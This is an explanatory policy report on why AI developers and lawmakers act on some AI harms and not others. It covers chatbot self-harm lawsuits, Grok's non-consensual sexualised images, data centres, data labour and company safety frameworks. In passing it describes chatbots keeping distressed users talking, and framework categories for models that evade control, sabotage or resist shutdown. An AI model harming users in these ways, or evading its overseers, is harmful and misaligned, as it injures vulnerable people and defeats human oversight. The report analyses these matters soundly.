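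Yet the reports still neglected several present harms. Only three mentioned environmental damage, and the researchers found that the reports overlooked data labour. Attention to extinction can't explain these omissions, because the reports did not discuss it. Attention to the promised benefits of AI is a more likely cause. On a scale of how fully the reports discussed each subject, the benefits of AI in government services scored 30 out of 36 and the risks scored 21. No report mentioned any risk of AI in agriculture. The choice of advisers may also have mattered. Of the 35 outsiders who advised New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and only three from civic groups.

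State governments are more likely to attend to present harms because they run police forces and benefit systems, so the US Senate is a harder test. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so present concerns did get time. But Leach argues that speculation about the future obscured current harms, and that most of this speculation was about benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators that his company's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but admitted that its current systems could not. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. Leach's method identifies recurring themes and doesn't measure how much time each subject took.

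If Leach is right, critics are correct that talk about the future draws attention away from present harms, but they have blamed the wrong kind of talk. What happened to Biden's order is consistent with this. Migineishvili and colleagues recount that the Trump administration began dismantling federal AI policies after the 2024 election because it saw them as barriers to innovation.

Extinction risk has since received some attention in the British Parliament. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Baroness Cass said that she shared a colleague's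 concern about chatbots and children but was "even more worried" about superintelligence. She could worry about both, as Hoes and Gilardi would expect, but a minister with time for only one bill would have to choose which to address.

Expert appointments are also scarce. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that in October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who often speaks about extinction risk, became chair of one of the working groups on the European Commission's code of practice for AI. Whether his appointment reduced attention to present harms depends on who would otherwise have chaired the group and what the group worked on.

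Whether attention to extinction risk takes money and staff time away from present harms remains largely untested, particularly inside companies. A developer that moves three researchers from bias to weapons testing has reduced its work on bias, while a developer that hires three new people for weapons testing has not. Outsiders would see only that both companies were publishing more about weapons.

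## How lawsuits, scandals and laws put a harm on a developer's agenda

Outsiders can rarely see how a developer allocates money and staff, but they can see how it responds to a lawsuit. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over her son's suicide. On the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company introduced changes meant to stop its chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors. The boy had died almost eight months earlier, and researchers had been writing about emotional dependence on chatbots for even longer, so it is unlikely that the company acted because it had just learned of the danger.

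### Three streams and a short window

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments suddenly act on problems they have known about for years. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, describes three "streams" that run mostly independently.

The first stream is problems. Officials start to see a situation as a problem when a statistic worsens, a disaster happens or people complain about an existing programme. The second is policies, the proposals that specialists draft and revise, often long before anyone in power wants them. A proposal is more likely to survive if it is workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who must approve it. The third is politics, which includes the public mood, elections, pressure groups and changes of personnel.

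A "policy window" opens when a change in the problem or politics stream makes action possible. Advocates then try to present a proposal they already have as a solution to the problem everyone is discussing. The window may close within weeks because officials think they have dealt with the matter, something else happens, or nobody has a workable proposal. A harm without a ready remedy can therefore get a lot of attention without leading to action.

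Kingdon was writing about the US federal government, so his model applies to companies only by analogy. A developer has no elections, so its politics consists of pressure from investors, customers, staff, courts and regulators. It can also act much faster than Congress. An engineer can block a type of request in a day, whereas a research programme takes months to staff. If policy windows are short, companies will tend to block requests rather than start research programmes.

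### Whether public attention moves policymakers

Public mood is part of Kingdon's politics stream, so we would expect policymakers to pay more attention to AI when the public does. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested this using 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 articles from *The New York Times*, all from January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff used keywords to identify three frames in the messages, namely innovation (growth and productivity), ethics (subjects such as bias, rights and safety) and competition (rivalry between countries, especially with China). A message could contain more than one frame.

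Schiff's first model compared two groups at a time, week by week. For the public and Congress, it had the form:

tweets by Congress = constant + b × tweets by the public + error

The number b measures how far congressional and public tweets rise and fall together. An ordinary regression treats each week's error as unrelated to the last, which is rarely true of attention. Schiff therefore used an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model, which allows for trends and for errors that carry over between weeks. The table shows how congressional tweets changed in weeks when public tweets were one standard deviation higher.

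| Frame | Extra tweets by Congress | Change from an average week | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets about AI | 1.49 | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | +3.7% | 0.733 |

A similar rise in congressional tweets predicted only 2.4 per cent more public tweets, a much weaker relationship than in the other direction. More coverage in *The New York Times* predicted 13.1 per cent more tweets by Congress.

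The second model, a vector autoregression, predicted each group's attention from all three groups' attention in the previous two weeks, which helps show who moved first. Public attention accounted for about 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. The effect was again clear for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics or competition.

Schiff's data can't show that Congress responds less to the public's ethical concerns about AI than to its economic ones. The conclusion that the public influences policymakers only when it discusses AI's economic side is therefore too strong. The estimates for innovation and ethics differ by 0.20 tweets a week. The standard error of that difference is about 0.26, calculated from the P values and assuming the two estimates are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

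Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics grew from almost none to about half, while the share of the public's rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Something other than these Twitter users must have drawn Congress's attention to ethics. People who use the hashtag #AI are an unusual sample of the public, and Schiff suspects that this explains their enthusiasm for innovation.

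Schiff acknowledges that the models leave out sudden events, so a shared cause such as a scandal could explain some of the agreement, as it could in the Chapel Hill study. This omission is important because, according to Kingdon, such events often open policy windows. The study also ends three years before ChatGPT's release, and a tweet commits a politician to very little.

Formal consultations seem to give the public even less influence. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) summarises Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson's comparison of AI consultations in three countries. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, mostly from academics, companies and policy insiders. The American consultation had 52 technical sub-questions, and Colombia released its draft plan two days before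 asking for comments. Moreno and Aaronson found limited adjustments in Australia and no clear changes in the other two countries.

One family with a lawyer can sue a company and force it to respond, even without a large or representative group of people behind it. If the case survives long enough, the family can also force the company to hand over documents.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Warnings about emotional dependence came well before the lawsuits. In December 2021 researchers at DeepMind and other institutions published a list of possible harms from language models, including the danger that people would trust a chatbot too much if it seemed human. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. In August 2024 OpenAI listed emotional reliance as a subject for further study in its system card for GPT-4o.

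Two former Google employees founded Character.AI in November 2021, and by March 2023 investors valued it at more than a billion dollars, although it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had formed an intense attachment to the company's chatbots, killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October.

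The changes made on the day of the lawsuit still let teenagers talk to the chatbots. Legal and political pressure then increased. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Other families sued. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they assessed the effects of companion chatbots on children. California passed a law on such chatbots in October, and on 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors.

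A day later, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would limit these chats to two hours a day until then and introduce age checks. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports the chief executive's figures of about 20 million monthly users, with fewer than 10 per cent saying they were under 18. On those figures, the company risked losing less than a tenth of its audience through the ban, though the true share may have been higher because teenagers can lie about their age.

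The lawsuits ended without a trial, so no jury decided whether Character.AI had caused Setzer's death. Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The agreement included Character.AI's two founders, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

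The lawsuits may have hastened Character.AI's failure, but the company had other serious problems when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. Its founders and dozens of staff had also left for Google two years before the filing.

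A buyer called Smirks and Pangs has since won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. A court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that state regulators are pushing back against the sale.

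OpenAI responded just as quickly to its first such lawsuit, which Adam Raine's parents filed on 26 August 2025, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. It published a list of planned safeguards the same day (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The family alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, and that the company had put session length ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025).

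Bloomberg Government reports an allegation that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI applied the remedy first where it faced well-established legal claims. No court has tested the allegation, and OpenAI may have had a better reason than legal risk for treating the two differently, since cutting off a suicidal person could also do harm.

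OpenAI then introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. In October it said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve ChatGPT's responses. It started estimating users' ages in January 2026, and in February it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though it said this was because few people still chose the model.

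The cases against OpenAI have multiplied. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes Raine's. Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* explains that the court found common questions of law and fact, so one San Francisco court now handles pretrial proceedings. The families were still litigating there on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

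Following lawsuits over self-harm, states have also sued OpenAI, including over harms that no bereaved family had raised. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly argue that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Their examples include suicide, bad medical and tax advice, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa's complaint has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

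### Grok's sexualised images

Researchers had known for years that people would use AI to undress others without their consent. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 96 per cent of the deepfake videos it located online were pornographic, and that those on pornographic sites were all of women. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had also drawn specific warnings. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users of the social network X were asking Grok to remove women's clothes in photographs. When xAI released an image and video tool with a "spicy" mode that August, consumer groups asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate.

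The practice became a scandal around the start of 2026, after X made it easier to edit other people's pictures with Grok. Users replied to women's photographs asking Grok to put the women in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group has a long-running dispute with Musk, but even a tenth of its estimate would be about 300,000 images.

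On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. Critics described this as charging for abuse. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

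That announcement came eight months after the report by 404 Media but only about two weeks after the scandal began. The restriction was imperfect. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still got sexualised pictures of people they had described as not consenting. Women who appear in such images have brought a proposed class action, and a federal judge in California refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

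### Data centres

In 2019, Emma Strubell and two colleagues drew attention to the energy used to train language models, and other researchers later estimated how much water data centres consume. These researchers warned mainly about emissions and natural resources. Residents who now fight data centres talk more about electricity bills, noise, water supplies and the loss of farmland.

Local opponents have been effective because they can often stop a project. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American data center projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large proposal. Google withdrew one in Indianapolis in September, and Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October.

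Microsoft then promised in *Community-First AI Infrastructure*, published in January 2026, to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the costs of its data centres, reduce their water use and stop asking for local property tax breaks. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises about electricity costs in January and February. These commitments could be worth a lot to people whose power bills are rising.

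Residents put data centres on the companies' agenda, but the companies responded mainly to the residents' concerns and did much less about the carbon emissions that Strubell and her colleagues described. A company can pay for a new gas-fired power station without reducing its emissions, and by 2025 developers had almost stopped reporting their models' environmental impact.

### Data and moderation labour

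The fourth case has had warnings, press coverage and lawsuits, so a lack of complaints can't explain why developers have changed so little. *Ghost Work*, a 2019 book by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, described the low pay and insecurity of online workers who support AI systems. In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers, hired through the contractor Sama, to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set the rate paid to Sama at $12.50 an hour.

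OpenAI told TIME that its contractor, Sama, was responsible for workers' pay and mental health support. Sama ended the work early and later stopped doing this kind of content labelling, so the scandal changed Sama's business more than OpenAI's. It is much harder for a developer to place responsibility on a contractor when the developer's own chatbot has talked with a teenager.

Workers have sued Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to leading developers, over pay and psychological harm from disturbing material. Scale AI's customers had commissioned much of the work but were not the main targets. In Kenya, however, former moderators sued Meta as well as its contractors, and an appeal court ruled in September 2024 that the case against Meta could continue.

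Workers have had some success when they could sue the company itself. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American content moderators who had developed post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions, and to provide counselling and tools that made disturbing videos less vivid. Although the case covered only American workers and concerned social network moderation rather than AI training, it shows that a lawsuit can improve this kind of work. However, only 8 per cent of AI model developers' release reports mention labour.

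### Why three of the harms got a response

The four cases differ in whether the victims are identifiable, whether the culprit is clear, how much legal risk the developer faces and what the remedy would cost.

| | Chatbots and self-harm | Grok's images | Data centres | Data labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Named teenagers and adults, with relatives who speak publicly | Women and children in recognisable photographs | Residents near a particular site | Many workers, often anonymous or bound by confidentiality agreements |
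| Culprit | The developer, although it disputes the cause | xAI and the users who made the requests | The company that wants the site | The contractor first, then the developer |
| Legal exposure | Product liability, wrongful death, consumer protection | Laws on privacy, sexual images and online safety | Refusal of permission to build | Falls mostly on contractors |
| Cost of the remedy | Some teenage users and the work of improving responses | Low, since the feature could be restricted | High, including grid costs and lost sites | Probably low for a large developer |
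| Main change | Age limits, parental controls, better responses | Restrictions on editing pictures | Promises to cover costs, withdrawn projects | Little change or disclosure |

The cost of fixing a harm poorly explains whether developers address it. Raising the pay of 1,000 full-time labellers by $5 an hour would cost a developer $10 million a year, assuming each works 2,000 hours. That is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing, and developers have accepted much larger costs for data centres. The council in Tucson could stop a company from building something it wanted, while a company can usually replace a labeller in Nairobi who resigns.

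Identifiable victims matter, but they don't seem to be enough to get a developer's attention. TIME interviewed workers who described what the material had done to them, and some Kenyan moderators have campaigned under their own names, but the legal and moral responsibility passes through a contractor. In the four cases, developers' attention tracks clear responsibility and the power to penalize them more closely than it tracks sympathy for the victims.

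Four cases can suggest this explanation but not prove it. They differ in more ways than the table lists, including where the victims live and how easily reporters can reach them, and several of the listed features occur together. The first three are also well known partly because companies responded to them. A stronger test would start with every harm researchers warned about in, say, 2021, record which ones led to lawsuits or bans, and check which ones companies acted on. It might find harms that companies ignored despite named victims and an obvious culprit.

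### A change to the product or to the research

Developers mostly responded to these cases by changing a product. A developer can add an age limit or a filter without learning much about the harm, and can remove it once attention fades. A lasting change would be a regular test, a permanent team or a research programme that continues after the lawsuit ends.

OpenAI took its clearest step in that direction in October 2025, when it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm. Unlike a one-off correction, a recurring test can catch a new model that is worse than the last one. Its effect depends on what OpenAI does when a model performs badly.

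A developer can also lose expertise on a harm when staff leave. Andrea Vallone, who led the team responsible for much of OpenAI's work on responding to distressed users, left around the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic. Her move may have put the subject on Anthropic's agenda.

Research funded by a company under legal pressure may not outlast the company. When Character.AI banned open-ended chats for minors, it also planned to establish an AI safety laboratory, but it later ran out of money. When it announced the sale of its platform, it said the buyer was committed to high standards of safety and privacy but didn't mention the laboratory.

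Laws can make a company's response to a harm last longer. California's 2025 law requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report annually on crisis referrals. Companies will have to keep those records even in a year without a scandal. The law also lets people harmed by a violation sue. These duties are still narrower than studying why some users become dependent on chatbots.

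The states' lawsuits against OpenAI concern research a little more directly. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite the company's unfulfilled pledge to give a larger share of its computing power to safety research. The states use the pledge as evidence that OpenAI created a false impression of safety. They do not ask a court to decide which harms OpenAI's researchers should study, and a judge would be poorly placed to make that choice.

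### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A federal investigation could in principle put more harms on a developer's agenda than a family's lawsuit, because an agency can ask about many harms at once and doesn't need an injured plaintiff. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC had confirmed sending Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and told the company that people at other AI developers had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

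Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models, though a company under investigation has reasons to emphasise the burden. Less than two months after the FTC confirmed the demands, it is too early to tell whether either developer has moved researchers to different work because of them.

The FTC's earlier inquiry into companion chatbots shows how hard it will be to isolate the effect. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors less than seven weeks after receiving the agency's order, but families, state officials and senators were pressing for the same thing. OpenAI now faces a similar mix of pressures. Evidence that work was redirected would have to come from changes in staff, budgets or regular tests on the subjects the FTC asked about, preferably compared with those at developers that had received no demand.

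The agency's legal powers also limit which harms it is likely to raise. It is using its authority over unfair and deceptive business practices, which applies much more easily to a false promise about privacy or children's safety than to a labeller's wages at a foreign contractor. A developer can reduce the risk of a deception claim by making its product match its promises or by making fewer promises. Making fewer promises is cheaper, but it would leave outsiders with even less information about how companies treat harm.

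## Which risks company safety frameworks name and which they leave out

A developer's safety framework is a published policy that names the severe risks the developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set thresholds. Of all a developer's promises, the ones in this framework are the most likely to affect what it studies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published a framework. A risk named in one can delay a release. Most harms in the news are not in any framework, and political scientists have long argued about what such omissions can prove.

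### Power over what gets discussed

"Two Faces of Power", a 1962 paper by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, was a reply to colleagues who studied power by looking at who won political arguments. Robert Dahl, for example, had examined disputes over redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and found that no single group won them all. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method misses disputes that never start. A group also has power if it can confine public debate to questions that don't threaten it, through rules, prevailing values or other people's fear of speaking up. They gave the example of a professor who resolves to challenge a university policy at a faculty meeting but stays silent once there, so that the minutes would show no conflict.

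Critics replied that nobody can observe a dispute that didn't happen. Every council ignores countless possible issues, mostly because no one cares about them. A company may not test for a harm because the subject is awkward, because it judged other dangers more serious, or because it never thought of that harm. Outsiders would see the same gap in each case.

Matthew Crenson partly got around the problem in 1971 by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed air pollution controls in 1949, while Gary, which was just as polluted, waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary's economy and hardly had to speak about the issue. His method requires similar organisations that treat the same problem differently. An organisation that changes its own list of risks is also useful, because it usually has to give a reason.

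### What five companies list

The table draws on two OpenAI documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European requirements. The table also draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The xAI column describes that company's framework of August 2025, so it may be less current than the others.

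| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | No threshold of its own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a separate area | Not a separate area |
| Loss of control | Yes, partly exploratory | Yes, as sabotage by misaligned AI | Yes, as misalignment | Yes | Yes |
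| Manipulation | In the legal framework only, without thresholds | No threshold | Yes | Not a separate area | Not a separate area |
| Social harms such as bias, poor labour conditions and pollution | No | No | No | No | No |

All five companies in the table list biological and chemical weapons, and none lists a social harm. A company can leave out a risk that it takes seriously. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, yet Anthropic (2026) proposed a law in June that would make developers test for "offensive cyber operations". Severity alone also doesn't keep a risk on a company's main list. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to a list of research topics, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

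OpenAI is unusually explicit about what does. To enter its main list, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can track the capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
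- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

It would be hard to show that most present harms meet the last two criteria. Employers discriminated against applicants long before 2021, and a court can order compensation. Low pay for data labellers also predates 2021, and a developer could fix it with a better contract. An advocate could argue that AI lets employers discriminate on a new scale, which the fourth criterion allows for, but would still have to show thousands of grave injuries or an enormous financial loss. So better evidence that these harms are common would not be enough to get them listed.

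### Persuasion at OpenAI, manipulation at Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. Its highest threshold for that category described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The company dropped the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would instead rely on its rules against political manipulation, its ban on campaigning and lobbying with its products, and its investigations of influence operations.

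OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion failed, though it pointed to its definition of severe harm. Measurement doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since the company had been publishing persuasion tests alongside its models. Propaganda usually works slowly, which counts against it under the fifth criterion, but a stolen election can be very hard to reverse. Because OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same document that removed persuasion, outsiders can't tell whether the criteria led to the decision or OpenAI wrote them with it in mind.

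Fortune reported that some safety experts praised the new framework's clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others had concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem of persuasion but didn't think this excused OpenAI from doing its part. He also asked OpenAI's own model, o3, to assess the company's argument. Its answer described the argument as logically coherent but strategically unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research topic. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence, but making persuasion a research topic would have been an easy compromise, because OpenAI created a research category in the same document for risks it could not yet test rigorously.

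Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) made the opposite choice and added a threshold for models with "powerful manipulative capabilities" that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company said the addition built on its existing research, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. A representative told Axios that it had new tests, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind therefore treated manipulation as a capability that a developer can measure in a model, whereas OpenAI treated it as a problem mainly for society and for its usage rules.

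Regulation may also explain Google's choice. In July 2025, two months before the change, the European Union published a code of practice that requires its signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and Google signed it. Google's research on manipulation is older than the final code, so both explanations may be true. OpenAI also signed, and it listed manipulation again in May 2026, in the document it wrote to meet legal requirements. Meta refused to sign, and the three areas its framework covers do not include manipulation. In these three cases, signing the code is a better predictor of listing manipulation than any difference in how persuasive the companies' models are.

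OpenAI's new entry on manipulation sets no tiers of danger, although the company sets three for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. OpenAI says its approach "remains exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area", but it first tracked persuasion almost two and a half years earlier. It also argues that monitoring after release suits the problem better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, since a single political post looks innocent until an investigator finds a thousand similar ones. It is less convincing for one-to-one persuasion, which researchers can measure in an experiment before release.

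Google DeepMind's threshold is also still tentative. The company described it as "exploratory" in March, when it reported a study comparing people who talked to an AI with people who didn't (Google DeepMind, 2026). The company kept the threshold when it revised its framework in April.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both define manipulation mainly as something outsiders do with a model. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, and Google DeepMind classifies manipulation as misuse. A companion chatbot that persuades a lonely teenager to keep talking doesn't fit either definition well, because no outsider is misusing it and the developer may have designed it to do this.

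### Discrimination in the European drafts

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, but the risk must be specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities". Independent experts drafted a code of practice, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, to turn this definition into practical steps. Companies don't have to sign it, but following it is a recognised way to show they comply with the Act.

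The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a separate list of risks that developers could consider. The final text of 10 July 2025 makes four risks compulsory for signatories:

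- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Automated AI research also lost its separate entry, so the drafters did not simply remove a social harm to make room for futuristic ones.

The code still requires signatories to consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, and it mentions discrimination, privacy, public mental health and the environment as examples. But each developer decides whether any of these is serious enough to count as systemic for its own model. A company can therefore comply without testing for discrimination, as long as it has gone through the process of considering it.

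Several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested to the Commission in March 2025 that the draft made assessing risks to rights and democracy voluntary. The Centre for Democracy and Technology's European office made a similar objection. Technology companies and their trade associations complained instead that the drafts went beyond the Act, and Meta gave this as a reason for refusing to sign.

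The drafters had a legal argument for the shorter list, unrelated to profit. A small, old model can reject job applicants as unfairly as a new one, so discrimination is not obviously specific to high-impact capabilities. But employers will hand over more decisions to more capable models, which could spread one model's bias across thousands of companies. The Act's definition also includes fundamental rights, and lawmakers presumably meant developers to do something about them.

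The drafts are better evidence than a simple omission would be, because they show that people considered discrimination, removed it from the main list and heard objections. They don't show whose influence was decisive. The appointment of Yoshua Bengio, who often speaks about extinction risk, doesn't obviously explain the removal, because his working group dealt with reducing risks and a different group with identifying them.

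### California's definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

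- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI's threshold is at least 40 times higher for casualties and 200 times higher for damage, taking "thousands" of victims as 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion. In its legal framework, OpenAI uses figures close to the law's but omits serious injuries. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and covers SB 53 in a separate document.

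The phrase "single incident" excludes more harms than California's 50-death threshold does. Suppose a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, each after a different conversation. The total would exceed the threshold, but no incident would involve more than one death. Lawmakers addressed self-harm in a separate law on companion chatbots, not in the law that governs what a developer must put in its framework.

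SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and none of the five companies' frameworks has a category for military use by a government customer. Yet reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) flagged the industry's move into military work as an emerging source of present harm.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the laws resemble the companies' lists. This is relevant to Bachrach and Baratz's work, because a company that writes the first list doesn't need to lobby against including the harms it left out. But METR, which introduced the idea of such policies, doesn't sell AI models, so commercial interest can't fully explain what the first lists contained.

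### What a listed risk gets

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each risk on its main list. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if it can help an expert create a dangerous new one. OpenAI must not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Staff run automated tests before each major release and report the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

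These rules disrupted OpenAI's work in August 2026, when the company found early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the computing power this monitoring requires as "a fifth of the machine". OpenAI estimated that it requires roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used by the monitored activity, not of everything the company runs.

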